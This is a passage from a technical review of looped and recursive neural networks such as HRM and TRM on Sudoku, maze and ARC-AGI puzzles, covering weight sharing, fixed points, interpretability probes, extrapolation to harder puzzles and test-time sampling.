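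URM scored 53.8% with one attempt on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 40.0% for TRM in the same study. Without the convolution, URM scored 45.3%. Another version, labelled as lacking the shortened gradient, scored 40.0%. Its results exactly match those of a plain looped transformer, so it apparently lacks the convolution too. If so, the convolution adds 8.5 points and the shortened gradient adds 5.3.

The design of the block mattered even more. The block used a gated feed-forward network, in which one set of values controls how much of another passes through. After removing the convolution, Gao and colleagues also replaced this network with a simpler kind, and the score fell from 45.3% to 29.8%. This loss has nothing to do with the number of repeats or the path of the gradient, so looping and good training can't make up for a block that is poor at the task.

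Gao and colleagues also compared shared and distinct layers at equal depth and computation. Four layers repeated eight times scored 40.0%, while 32 distinct layers of the same width, with eight times as many parameters, scored 23.8%. This agrees with the Sudoku result, although some of the ordinary stacks may have trained badly. One with 16 wider layers scored 0.0% on the first attempt, below much smaller stacks.

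### Can recursion be separated from its training?

Parts of the gain can be attributed to either training or layer sharing. TRM's 30.9-point gain on Sudoku comes from training, because only the gradient changed and the forward calculation stayed the same. The rise from 2.6% to 32.6% comes mostly from sharing, because shared layers replaced distinct ones while the effective depth and the feedback stayed the same.

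Deep supervision is harder to separate from recursion because each supervision step runs the same network again from where it left off. Adding a step to training therefore adds a round of both recursion and feedback. ARC Prize's experiment with one, two and eight loops changed both together. Its test with a single loop shows that much of the benefit is already in the weights by the end of training, but the network learned those weights by training on repeated steps.

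A stack of 672 distinct layers could be trained the same way, producing an answer and receiving a weight update after every 42 layers. The first update would change only the first 42 layers, so the next 42 would run exactly as they would have without it. In a loop, the update changes the layers that are about to run again. The immediate updates that worked so well for Huang and colleagues therefore depend on sharing weights between segments, and their benefit comes from the training procedure and weight sharing together.

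Sharing weights between supervision steps may also matter more than sharing them within each step. Ingolfsson and colleagues' untied TRM, with 14 distinct layers, still solved 69.8% of the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles when trained with TRM's full procedure. A network from Huang and colleagues, with six distinct layers run seven times and feedback only at the end, solved 4.8%. The first network applied 672 layers per puzzle and the second only 42, so depth must explain some of the gap. But a block with many distinct layers can evidently do well if training repeats the whole block and corrects it after each supervision step.

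## What happens inside the network as it repeats?

A recursive network could reach its answer in at least three ways. It could deduce the answer, fixing cells in the order in which the clues force them, as in the 4×4 example. It could start from a rough grid and correct a little of it at every step. Or it could search, settling on one complete guess after another until one is right. All three can end in a correct grid, so researchers can't tell them apart by accuracy. They have therefore examined the states between steps and altered some of them to see how the answer changes.

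### Long plateaus and sudden solutions

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, measured HRM's error after every supervision step. Averaged over the test puzzles, the error falls smoothly, as gradual refinement would predict. On most individual puzzles, however, it drops quickly at first, stays almost level for many steps, and then either falls to zero within a step or two or never gets there. The average looks smooth because the sudden drops come at different steps on different puzzles.

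To see what happens during a plateau, Ren and Liu plotted the state along the two directions in which it varied most. They sorted the resulting paths by eye into four kinds:

| Path of the state | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Reaches the solution in the first few steps | Solved |
| Stays near one point for many steps, then leaps to another | Solved |
| Wanders or oscillates | Failed |
| Settles at a point that gives a wrong grid | Failed |

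On one puzzle of the second kind, HRM was started from many states around the wrong point and the right one. It found the solution in one or two steps when it started nearer the right point, but when it started nearer the wrong point, it stayed there for a varying number of steps, or permanently. A solver that deduced each digit from the clues should reach the same answer wherever it starts.

Ren and Liu also counted rule violations in the grids around these two points. A digit that appears twice in the same row, column or box adds 1 to the count, and one that appears three times adds 2. From the wrong point to the right one, the count rises slightly and then falls to zero. This might explain why HRM gets stuck, since small changes to the wrong grid raise the count. But Ren and Liu think it is premature to conclude that HRM minimises this count.

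A sudden jump doesn't rule out deduction. Someone solving a hard Sudoku by hand may also be stuck for a long time before finding a digit that lets them fill in the rest. The measurement also doesn't show what happens between the 24 layer applications in each supervision step.

Relabelling the digits gives stronger evidence. Swapping all the 1s and 5s changes the digits' names but leaves the puzzle the same. Ren and Liu ran HRM on nine relabelled versions of each puzzle and took a majority vote among the runs that the halting head marked as finished. Accuracy rose from 55.0% to 73.2%. If HRM applied the rules in the same way to every digit, it would solve either all versions of a puzzle or none, and voting would not improve accuracy.

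### Failing with one blank cell

HRM can also fail on puzzles that are almost complete. Ren and Liu took solved Sudokus and removed one row or a single cell. HRM kept the correct answer only about 75% of the time. Often it found the solution in the first steps and then changed it to a wrong grid. Sometimes it never produced a correct grid, even with one cell missing. It can also overwrite the clues, since its design doesn't force the output to repeat them.

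These puzzles are very different from the training puzzles, which were all extremely hard. On hard test puzzles, HRM kept a correct answer once it had found one. The failures therefore show that it hadn't learned a rule as general as "write in the missing digit", but we can infer little from them about how it solves hard puzzles.

The remedy was simple. For each training puzzle, Ren and Liu added a copy with some of the blanks already filled in. This removed the failures on easy puzzles and also helped on hard ones. They combined it with relabelling and with voting among ten copies of the network, saved at different points in the later half of training. Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme was as follows:

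| Method at test time | Trained on hard puzzles only | Trained with easier copies too |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| Ten saved networks | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Relabelled puzzles | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Both | 85.4% | 96.9% |

On Maze-Hard, the ten saved networks raised accuracy from 74.5% to 92.1%, and also swapping the start and the goal brought it to 93.3%.

Ren and Liu argue that extra attempts help a model that guesses much more than one that reasons carefully. But voting among several networks improves many kinds of model, including ones that don't guess. If the halting head rejects most wrong grids, as Illouz found for TRM, one successful attempt can also be enough to win the vote. The 96.9% is therefore closer to a measure of how often at least one attempt succeeds, and reaching it would take around a hundred runs per puzzle if every saved network tried every version.

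### Replacing the state partway through

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* used activation patching, which copies a state from one run into another to see what information it carries. On Sudoku, replacing the high-level state z_H at step 4 with the one from a different puzzle lowered the share of correct cells from 78.3% to 17.7%, even though HRM still had the right clues and 11 more steps to recover. Two unrelated Sudoku solutions agree in about 11% of their cells, so very little of the original answer was left. The output moved towards the other puzzle, even overwriting some of the clues. Replacing the low-level state z_L at the same step lowered the share of correct cells by only 2.3 points.

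On Sudoku, z_H carries the answer from step to step, and a wrong answer can persist even when it contradicts the clues. This is more consistent with the false solutions Ren and Liu describe than with deduction.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* nevertheless describes HRM as performing "constraint-aware iterative refinement". Part of the evidence comes from holding z_H fixed after a chosen step. Accuracy fell less the later z_H was frozen. Freezing it near the start lowered cell accuracy by 9.1 points, while freezing it from step 4 onward lowered it by 2.0. But these are averages over 1,000 puzzles, and they would show the same pattern if each puzzle were solved suddenly at a different step, so the results are compatible with Ren and Liu's account.

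On mazes, by contrast, HRM made most of its gains by the second supervision step. Its answer contained a valid route in 24.7% of mazes after one step, 88.7% after two and about 93% by the end. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) found similar timing in the network's internal states, which change most at the first step on mazes and over several steps on Sudoku. On ARC-AGI, the amount of change did not drop sharply at any single step.

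HRM applies its layers only 48 times in two supervision steps, while the shortest routes in Maze-Hard are over 110 cells long. It therefore can't be finding most of these routes by moving a mark one cell per layer. Attention can carry information much further in a single layer, but these measurements don't show which faster method HRM uses.

The two states also have different roles on mazes. Replacing z_L with the z_L from another maze lowered the share of valid routes by 43 to 56 points from step 4 onward, while replacing z_H had little effect until the last step. Jolicoeur-Martineau's reading of z_H as the answer and z_L as scratch space fits Sudoku but apparently not every task.

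### Information that HRM may not use

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from a network's state. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, probes detected with about 88% accuracy whether a cell's digit was repeated in its row, column or box. Each probe relies on one direction in the state, and removing that direction affected HRM's answers no more than removing a random one. A probe can therefore find information in a state without showing that the network uses it in that form.

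Some of the probes were also less informative than their accuracy suggests. The probe for whether a cell was correct scored 82.5%, but about 82% of HRM's cells were correct, so always answering "correct" would have done about as well. The probe for valid maze routes scored 95.7%, but about 93% of routes were valid.

The study also used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rebuild each state from a few active features, ideally with one meaning each. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku cell accuracy by 3.63 points, compared with 3.40 for 50 random features. In an HRM trained with gradients through all the updates in a supervision step, the drops were 29.64 and 29.63 points. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* concludes that HRM's computation is spread across the whole state.

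A simpler explanation may be that copying errors caused most of the drop in performance. An autoencoder never rebuilds a state perfectly, and HRM had to continue from the imperfect copy in both tests. In that case, it would hardly matter which features were missing. Running HRM on copies with no features removed would show how much of the drop comes from copying.

### Fixed points and contraction

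Whether a network reaches a fixed point, where further updates change nothing, and whether it always reaches the same one, depends on what its updates do to the distance between states. An update F is a contraction if it brings any two states a and b closer by at least a constant factor:

‖F(a) − F(b)‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖, with L < 1

The earlier example F(s) = 0.5s + θ halves the distance between any two states, so L is 0.5. A contraction has exactly one fixed point, and repeated updates approach it from any starting state. HRM's update can't be a contraction everywhere, because different starting states for the same puzzle can lead to different endpoints. It may still be a contraction near each endpoint.

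*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* tracked z_H on 200 Sudokus. The size of the change in z_H per step fell from about 3.0 to 0.09 on the 93 puzzles that HRM solved, while z_H kept oscillating on the 107 that it failed. This suggests that a settled state is a sign of a correct answer, but some settled states give wrong answers and some correct answers come from states that haven't settled.

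*Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) describes a Sudoku run that had almost completely stopped changing after 512 updates but had a wrong answer. Its grid obeyed the row, column and box rules but contradicted one clue. Other runs ended in cycles. One on Tapa, a shading puzzle, repeated every seven updates with a wrong answer, while one on Light Up, a lamp-placing puzzle, repeated every three updates with a correct answer. Settling is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer.

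The usual measure of settling is the residual, the size of the change the next update would make. Daulbaev, Glazkov and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reasoning on the Simplex* that a small residual doesn't guarantee a nearby fixed point. For instance, the update s → s + 0.001 always has a residual of only 0.001, but the state never stops moving.

### Rounding errors that fade or build up

Rounding can be used to test contraction in TRM. Ingolfsson and colleagues rounded the weights and activations (the numbers the network calculates as it runs) and compared the states with those of an unrounded TRM. With 8 bits per number, the difference was largest after the first supervision step and shrank over the remaining steps. Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme was 84.2% with rounding and 84.1% without. Later updates evidently corrected most of the difference caused by rounding, as they would if the update were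 contractive near its usual path.

With 4 bits per number and a single scale for each whole array, the difference between the two models' output scores instead grew from about 970 at the first step to about 1,150 at the last, and the difference in the latent state stayed large. TRM solved no puzzles and got only about 25% of cells right.

Four bits per number can be enough if each small block of numbers has its own scale. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so a single scale wide enough for a few very large activations rounds the small ones coarsely. When Ingolfsson and colleagues gave each block its own scale, 4-bit accuracy recovered to 80.1%.

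Contraction can't remove an error that recurs at every update. If L is 0.9 and each update adds an error of 1 in the same direction, the total approaches 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Errors in random directions partly cancel. Averaging the results of several runs didn't restore the coarse 4-bit model's accuracy, which suggests that its errors were systematic. On mazes, where TRM settles in about three steps, errors had fewer steps in which to build up, and accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 77.7%. Reusing the same weights makes the problem worse but isn't its only cause, since the untied TRM also solved only 1.6% of Sudokus after the same 4-bit rounding.

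This is better evidence for contraction than a falling residual, because it shows what happens to a disturbed state. But Ingolfsson and colleagues inferred contraction from these curves without measuring L. And the 8-bit result shows only that TRM returns to its usual path, which leads to a wrong answer on about 16% of puzzles.

### Training the network to settle

A fixed-point solver performed poorly in TRM, so Jolicoeur-Martineau concluded that reaching a fixed point isn't essential. Later models, however, have done well by using several methods to push their states toward settling.

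Huang and colleagues train their Equilibrium Reasoner to reach the right answer from many different states, without requiring an exact fixed point. They start each training run from a new random state and add a little noise to every update. With 16 steps, accuracy rose only from 84.8% to 86.4% on Sudoku-Extreme, but from 44.9% to 82.2% on Maze-Unique.

Running the model for 64 steps at test time raised both scores further, to 93.0% of the Sudokus and 88.9% of the mazes. Huang and colleagues then ran it from 128 random starting states and kept the answer from the run whose state was changing least at the end. This search among guesses raised accuracy to 99.8% on the Sudokus and 93.0% on the mazes, using 512 times the original number of steps. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* also attributes its model's gains to following many random paths.

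Choosing the most settled run doesn't work reliably for an ordinary TRM. It can do worse than a majority vote because some runs settle firmly on wrong answers. Huang and colleagues changed the training in a way that made settling a useful sign of correctness, and choosing the most settled run then matched or beat voting.

*Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes FPRM, a model that repeats its updates until the residual falls below a threshold. Some updates keep overshooting the fixed point and never settle. For example, F(s) = 2.2 − 1.2s has a fixed point at 1, but starting from 1.1 gives 0.88, then 1.144, and the swings keep growing. FPRM reduces such swings by moving only part of the way to the new value at each update. Moving halfway from 1.1 to 0.88 gives 0.99, and the next half-step gives 1.001.

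FPRM scored 94.2% on Sudoku-Extreme, while a TRM of the same size, with attention, scored 72.6% when Movahedi and colleagues reran it. Not all of the difference comes from settling, because they also rescaled the vectors before each part of a layer instead of after it. This made long loops easier to train, and accuracy kept rising for almost twice as many layer applications as it did with rescaling afterward.

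Results for other models of this kind are less consistent. *Solve the Loop* (2026) reports 91.4% on Sudoku-Extreme for a 27-million-parameter model trained explicitly to find fixed points, but Movahedi and colleagues got 71.4% when they tried to reproduce that result. The 7-million-parameter version scored 54.3%, well below TRM.

FPRM may have succeeded where Jolicoeur-Martineau failed because it can calculate gradients through several updates, while keeping TRM's repeated feedback. Jolicoeur-Martineau tried the solver to better justify HRM's one-step gradient, which does badly in TRM even without a solver. If this explanation is right, the one-step gradient was a bigger problem than seeking a fixed point.

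A network can also be built so that a fixed point must exist. Daulbaev and colleagues made the state a set of probabilities for the digits in each cell, because any continuous update that turns one such set into another has at least one fixed point. Their model reached 95.1% on Sudoku-Extreme and 92.0% on Maze-Hard.

*Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) proves the stronger result that its own network has only one fixed point, and approaches it from any start, if each update mixes enough of the encoded puzzle back into the state. This would remove other endpoints like those where HRM gets stuck, but the remaining one could still give a wrong grid. Very strong contraction also makes a long loop less useful. With L at 0.1, three updates reduce the influence of the starting state to a thousandth, so further updates change almost nothing.

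### Errors that more loops can't fix

In the masked diffusion model of Carballo-Castro and colleagues, the loops revise the predictions while the board stays fixed. The model then writes in several digits, using the predicted probabilities to choose each one independently of the others.

Suppose two blank cells must hold a 1 and a 2, in either order. The correct prediction for each cell is 50% for 1 and 50% for 2. If the model draws the two digits independently, it writes the same digit in both cells half the time. More loops can't fix this, because both predictions are already correct. The model avoids the error if it fills one cell first and then predicts the other with that digit in place.

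Carballo-Castro and colleagues use an exact version of this distinction. If p* is the true joint distribution of the cells being filled, pᵢ* is the true distribution for cell i and qᵢ is the model's prediction, then

D(p* ‖ ∏qᵢ) = [ΣH(pᵢ*) − H(p*)] + ΣD(pᵢ* ‖ qᵢ)

D measures how far one distribution is from another, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The part in square brackets is the joint error, which comes from treating related cells as independent. In the example it is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. The last sum is the error in the individual predictions, and loops can reduce only this part when the choice of cells is fixed.

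Five loops cut the error in the individual predictions 6- to 43-fold. They could not affect the joint error, because Carballo-Castro and colleagues had fixed the order of filling in advance. On boards with 6 to 500 solutions, extra loops raised the share of runs without a rule violation from 14% to 36% with 8 denoising steps, and from 30% to 65% with 16. With perfect predictions for each cell, the shares would have been 41% and 70%. After five loops, 83% to 88% of the remaining clashes between digits written at the same time were joint errors.

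In this model, repetition therefore seems to refine a prediction, and the model guesses when it writes in the digits. HRM and TRM have no separate stage for writing in digits, so the result doesn't directly apply to them. Joint errors matter only for puzzles with several solutions, such as the N-Queens boards.

### Latent steps as policy improvement

Asadulaev, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator*, describe TRM's recursion in the language of reinforcement learning. There, a policy assigns probabilities to possible actions, and policy improvement shifts probability towards better ones. In TRM, the actions are the symbols that could go in a cell. Decoding the answer before and after a recursion step gives two policies, π and π⁺, and each symbol a gets an improvement score:

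A(a) = log π⁺(a) − log π(a)

Relying slightly more on the step reduces the error if the correct symbol's score is above the average score, weighted by the current probabilities. Suppose the current probabilities of 3, 5 and 7 are 50%, 30% and 20%, and the step changes them to 40%, 50% and 10%. The scores are about −0.22, 0.51 and −0.69, and their weighted average is about −0.10. Relying slightly more on the step therefore reduces the error if the answer is 5 and increases it if the answer is 3 or 7.

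Asadulaev and colleagues use this to identify "dead compute", steps that don't improve the prediction. They trained TRM with a separate target for each step. The first target is a heavily corrupted version of the solution, and later ones get closer to the correct solution. This cut the number of passes through the network by a factor of 18 while maintaining performance, so different training seems able to avoid much of TRM's usual repetition.

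The argument is weaker as an account of what happens inside TRM, because it assumes that the later policy behaves like one conditioned on the answer being good. For a complete step, the test also only measures whether the correct symbol became more probable, so a deduction, a small correction and a lucky jump to another guess could all pass. A more direct test of deduction would compare the order in which cells reach their final values with the order in which the clues force them, and check whether changing one clue affects only the cells that depend on it.

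## Do extra repetitions solve harder puzzles than those seen in training?

A network that has learned a general procedure should solve larger puzzles than it trained on if it runs for longer. Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard can't test this, because their training and test puzzles are the same size. A high score on them shows that a network can solve new puzzles of a familiar kind. Researchers also need out-of-distribution tests, in which the test puzzles differ from the training puzzles in a known way. *DART* (2026) lists two ways to make such puzzles harder: enlarging them and giving less information in the problem.

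### Longer strings and larger mazes

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues trained looped networks on three kinds of easy problems and tested them on harder ones. In the prefix-sum task, the network reads a string of bits and must output 1 at each position where the number of 1s so far is odd, and 0 elsewhere, so 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes 1, 1, 0, 1. The training strings had 32 bits and the test strings had 40 or 44. The training mazes were 9×9 and the test mazes 13×13. For chess, the network had to find the best move in each puzzle. It trained on 600,000 puzzles with low difficulty ratings and was tested on 100,000 with higher ones.

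These networks were convolutional, which means that each layer combines each position only with its near neighbours. The same weights therefore work on an input of any size. The looped networks repeated a block of four layers, and the control networks had the same number of layers but separate weights in each block. At equal effective depth, they solved these shares of the harder problems:

| Test problems | Effective depth | Shared layers | Distinct layers |
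|---|---|---|---|
| 40-bit strings | 40 | 25.0% | 22.2% |
| 40-bit strings | 48 | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| 13×13 mazes | 20 | 12.7% | 7.9% |
| 13×13 mazes | 44 | 29.7% | 22.5% |

Sharing helps here even without extra repeats, though the gap in the first row is small enough to be due to chance. Both kinds of network scored above 99% on new strings of the training length, so testing only at that length would not have shown the difference.

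The larger gain comes from running the network for longer than in training, which an ordinary stack can't do. With extra repeats, the looped networks solved more than 90% of the harder strings. Networks trained on small mazes with 20 repeats solved about half of the larger mazes, and over 70% with five more repeats.

Adding distinct layers did not have the same effect. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained stacks of 132, 264 and 528 layers, which all fitted the 32-bit training strings well. The best results were 53% on 40-bit strings and 27% on 44-bit strings, neither from the deepest stack. A very deep stack can evidently fit its training data without learning a procedure that works on longer inputs, at least on a very simple task.

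The chess gains were modest. They are also harder to interpret, because the ratings reflect how often people solve a puzzle, which may be a poor measure of how much computation it requires.

### Overthinking

Schwarzschild and colleagues took each answer from the repeat at which the network was most confident. This partly hid the fact that the networks gave worse answers when they ran for too long, a problem that *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) called overthinking. On chess puzzles, accuracy dropped sharply after about 70 repeats.

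These networks received the problem only once, at the start, so any error in the state could damage their only copy of it. They also trained with a fixed number of repeats, so they could learn behaviour that worked only at a particular repeat.

Bansal and colleagues fed the problem back into the network at every repeat, which they call recall. They also let the network run for a random number of repeats without calculating gradients, then trained it to reach the solution from there in a random number of further repeats. HRM and TRM use close variants of both techniques.

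The results were much better than in 2021. After training on 32-bit strings with at most 30 repeats, the network solved 97% of 512-bit strings in about 200 repeats. Without recall, it solved at most a handful. Networks with both changes, trained only on 9×9 mazes, solved 97% of 59×59 mazes, while networks with recall alone solved 83%. The same design solved 74 of 100 201×201 mazes using 2,000 repeats, or about 10,000 layers. In 20 of the 26 mazes it failed to solve, only one pixel was wrong.

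Stacks of distinct layers equal in depth to 30 repeats failed completely on the 59×59 mazes. This is limited evidence about weight sharing, because each convolutional layer moves information by only one pixel, and a stack of that depth may have too few layers to follow a long route, whatever its weights.

Success on somewhat larger problems also doesn't guarantee success on much larger ones. When Bansal and colleagues weighted errors more heavily at later repeats, the network solved 93.8% of 33×33 mazes but none of the 59×59 ones.

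They also tested whether the network could recover from a wrong state. After 50 repeats on one 13×13 maze, they replaced the network's state with the state from another maze. The network with recall still solved the original maze. In a similar test on Sudoku, HRM moved towards the answer to the wrong puzzle. HRM also receives the puzzle repeatedly, so recall alone isn't enough to make a network correct itself.

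### A solved region that grows with each loop

Zhang and colleagues studied how looped transformers combine lists of cup shuffles. In the networks that learned the task, the correct part of the output began at the start of the list and grew by a roughly constant number of positions per loop. They call its edge the frontier. When they replaced the state at one position partway through a run, the damage spread only to later positions that the frontier had not yet passed. This is good evidence that the loops carry out successive steps of a calculation.

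The frontier's speed v depends on how many loops the network had in training. If it trains with T loops on lists of length n, it has to solve about n/T positions per loop, and Zhang and colleagues found that

v ≈ n/T

They call this the budget law. For shuffles of four cups, the median speeds were as follows:

| Loops in training for a list of length n | 2n | n | n/2 | n/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
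| Positions per loop required | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Positions per loop measured | 0.51 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

The looped networks evidently learn a method that is just fast enough. Much faster methods exist, including one that combines shuffles in pairs and needs only about log₂ n rounds, but the networks didn't learn it. The law doesn't always hold. With even shuffles of five cups, the speed reached only about 2.5 when training required 4. On the easy task of tracking whether a count is odd, the speed never fell below 1, however many loops were available.

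The clearest example comes from a network that handled all 120 shuffles of five cups. It first learned to combine two shuffles, then trained on longer lists with one loop per position. On lists of 32 shuffles, it got these shares of positions right:

| Loops at test time | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions correct | 13% | 26% | 38% | 51% | 78% | 99% |
| Predicted at one position per loop | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 50% | 75% | 100% |

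After 16 loops, the network hasn't reached the second half of the list yet, so errors there don't count as failures. On lists of 64 items, its accuracy is still close to the prediction after 32 loops, at 51%, but after 48 loops it is 64% instead of the predicted 75%.

Extra loops can also improve a network trained with too few. Zhang and colleagues trained four-cup networks with about eight loops for lists of 32. These networks got 69% of positions right with eight loops at test time and 97% with 16, but overthinking reduced their accuracy to 78% at 48 loops. Networks that added numbers modulo 60 dropped further, from 74% at 16 loops to 5% at 48. Networks trained with more loops per position were more stable.

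The budget law gives an estimate of when to stop. The frontier takes about n/v loops to reach the end of a list, and v can be measured on lists of the training length. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, stopping after that many loops gave close to the best accuracy achieved with any number of loops.

A trained network can also change speed. When Zhang and colleagues took networks with a speed of 1 and continued training them with fewer loops, the speed rose to about 2 in all four attempts. Training from scratch usually failed on the same five-cup task, so the hard part seems to be finding the procedure in the first place.

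Their networks did not extrapolate as far as the convolutional ones. On the prefix-sum task, two of four runs trained on 32-bit strings got every bit right on 100% and 96% of 128-bit strings, but neither solved any 256-bit strings. The other two runs already failed at 64 bits. Zhang and colleagues suggest that convolution protects the calculation because each position receives information only from nearby positions, whereas attention lets distant ones interfere. If so, extrapolation depends on the kind of block being repeated as well as on the repetition, and most recent puzzle solvers use attention.

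### Harder puzzles of the same size

A network may fail on a larger puzzle for reasons that have nothing to do with the number of repeats. Its attention may spread over too many positions, for example. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, therefore kept the size fixed and made puzzles that needed more rounds of calculation:

- Sudokus with more blank cells. Between 20% and 50% of cells were blank in training, and up to 70% in testing.
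- Graphs of 16 points, in which the network had to find which points it could reach from a given one. The longest paths had 12 steps.
- Sums of two 32-bit numbers, with a digit carried across as many as 28 positions.

Each network ran for 16 steps in training and up to 128 in testing. The training set had 800 examples per difficulty level, without reshuffled copies. Four criteria defined a useful loop. Accuracy on harder puzzles should rise when the network runs for longer than in training. On these puzzles, the network should take longer to settle, and it should settle on correct answers. The correct answer should form gradually, and further steps shouldn't spoil it.

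The table shows accuracy on the lowest difficulty level above those used in training, first with 16 steps, then with the best number of steps. CoRE is Viakhirev and colleagues' own model. On Sudoku, it passes information along rows, columns and boxes. Its training also penalises the size of the last update, which encourages the state to settle.

| Model | Sudoku | Reachable points | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
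| CoRE | 19% → 34% | 92% → 92% | 13% → 17% |
| CoRE without the penalty | 1% → 3% | 97% → 97% | 14% → 15% |
| TRM-style network | 14% → 21% | 55% → 56% | 80% → 82% |
| URM-style network | 0% → 0% | 28% → 28% | 66% → 72% |

Extra steps help much less here than they did with the convolutional networks. The figures may be slightly too high, because Viakhirev and colleagues chose the best number of steps using the test puzzles. On the graphs, no puzzle needed more than the 16 steps used in training, so the 92% shows that CoRE can handle longer paths than it trained on, but not that running it for more steps helps.

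CoRE's Sudoku result is the clearest gain, but only 6% of the puzzles at that level had a single solution, and any legal grid counted as correct. The network's solution matched the answer key in 6.2% of cases. Much of its success therefore came from completing grids that allowed many answers, which is a different skill from deducing the only possible one. These Sudokus also have little in common with Sudoku-Extreme, since they all came from rearranging one basic pattern.

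Adding reshuffled copies of the training puzzles reduced CoRE's accuracy on the harder level from 34% to 5%, though it still solved puzzles at the training levels. Viakhirev and colleagues think this suggests that covering more of the familiar puzzles does not replace learning a procedure. The result is for one model, but it matters because TRM's usual Sudoku training relies heavily on such copies.

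When Viakhirev and colleagues added the penalty on the last update to a plain looped network, its best accuracy on the harder sums rose from 12% to 88%. The penalty also eliminated a drop in accuracy of up to 91 percentage points that could occur when the network ran for 128 steps.

Settling protects an answer because it limits how far the state can still move. Suppose the next update moves the state by 0.1, and every later update moves it half as far as the one before. The state can then move at most 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2 in total. If the nearest state that would give a different answer is 0.3 away, no number of further steps can change the answer. In the experiments, none of the 17 competent networks whose states settled lost more than 0.4 points when run longer. But settling preserves wrong answers just as well. Without its links along rows, columns and boxes, CoRE settled more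 strongly than any other version and solved no Sudokus.

### New targets in arithmetic and the Game of Life

The puzzle solver of Shakhvalieva and colleagues scored about twice as high as TRM on calculations with larger results than any in training and combinations of digits that never appeared there. This shows that the newer model, with its more stable training, learned something more general. However, the calculations were no longer than those in training, and a larger result doesn't necessarily need more steps, so the test measures how well the models handle new values rather than longer chains of reasoning.

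This kind of generalisation can also decline during training. With one choice of gradient length, accuracy on the larger results peaked early at 20.9% and ended at 7.9%, while accuracy on the range seen in training ended at 99.5%.

The Game of Life tests seem closer to running a rule for longer. For each starting grid, Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained on the early generations and tested on generations up to 10 steps past the last one used in training. They also tested on new starting grids. Their model averaged 65.8% across these tests, almost the same as on the range of generations used in training. TRM stayed at about 7%.

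But the cut-off differed from grid to grid. A network tested on generation 20 of one grid may well have trained on generation 20 of others, so the tests don't necessarily require more applications of the rule than it had practised. In one run that Shakhvalieva and colleagues examined closely, accuracy was as high 10 generations past the cut-off as one generation past. Accuracy also stopped improving after three to five supervision steps, although they let the model run for 24. Three steps contain 144 layer applications, which could be enough to apply the rule up to 50 times in order, the longest sequence in the data. The model may therefore be simulating the game, but the test doesn't show that extra steps let it simulate further.

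Raising the number of supervision steps above the training limit helped most on arithmetic and Sudoku. It made little difference on mazes, the Game of Life and ARC-AGI.

### More steps or more runs

On Sudoku-Extreme, extra steps raise accuracy even though the test puzzles are no harder than the training ones. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* reports these averages over three training runs, all for networks trained with 16 supervision steps or the equivalent:

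| Steps at test time | 16 | 32 | 128 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain looped transformer | 61.7% | 64.5% | 65.8% | 66.1% |
| HRM | 56.8% | 60.2% | 63.8% | 65.4% |
| TRM | 83.6% | 86.6% | 90.4% | 92.1% |

None of the three loses accuracy with extra repetitions, even at 20 times the training length. With more steps, TRM solves about half of the puzzles it had failed at 16, but the gains shrink. Going from 128 to 320 steps takes two and a half times the computation and adds 1.7 points. Many of the runs that still fail are probably stuck near a wrong grid, as HRM's often are, and more of the same updates may never free them.

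Randomness is another way to help a network escape when it is stuck. GRAM, the model introduced in *Generative Recursive Reasoning*, adds a random change to its high-level state after each update. The network learns both the average direction of the change and how widely it varies. During training, an extra component that receives the solution as input generates the changes. A penalty keeps them close to those the network would make without the solution, which isn't available at test time.

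GRAM solved 86.6% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles with one run per puzzle, and 96.1% with a majority vote over 20 runs. The 20 runs took about as much arithmetic as 320 steps of TRM, which solved 92.1%. They were also 15 times faster, at 184 milliseconds per puzzle compared with 2,755, because they can happen in parallel.

On Sudoku, most of the benefit came from having varied runs to choose from, rather than from learning a direction for the random changes. GRAM did just as well, at 96.0%, when its random changes had no preferred direction. An ordinary TRM with random starting states and a vote over 20 runs reached 91.2%. The learned direction mattered on 8×8 N-Queens boards, which often have several solutions. Removing it lowered GRAM's accuracy with 20 runs from 100% to 62.1%.

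Randomness can make a trained TRM more accurate without retraining. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026) added noise to the model's state at every supervision step, ran it many times and kept the answer that the halting head rated highest. Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 87.3% to 98.75%.

On one puzzle that TRM had failed, 8 of 100 noisy runs reached the solution. If every run has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of K runs succeeds is

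1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at 8%, the chance that at least one run is correct is 34% for 5 runs, 88% for 25 and more than 99.9% for 100. But about 92 of those 100 runs would be wrong, and a majority vote would fail if most of them gave the same wrong grid, so the network also needs a way to identify the correct answer. On a validation set of five kinds of pencil puzzle, at least one of 100 runs was correct for 96.0% of puzzles. Using the halting head to choose among the runs gave a correct answer for 94.6% of puzzles, compared with 86.2% for voting.

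Sghaier and colleagues also used the same amount of computation for a single long run. Running TRM for 1,600 steps instead of 16 raised its accuracy on those puzzles only from 81.2% to 83.4%. Longer runs helped more on 16×16 N-Queens boards, though many short runs still did at least as well.

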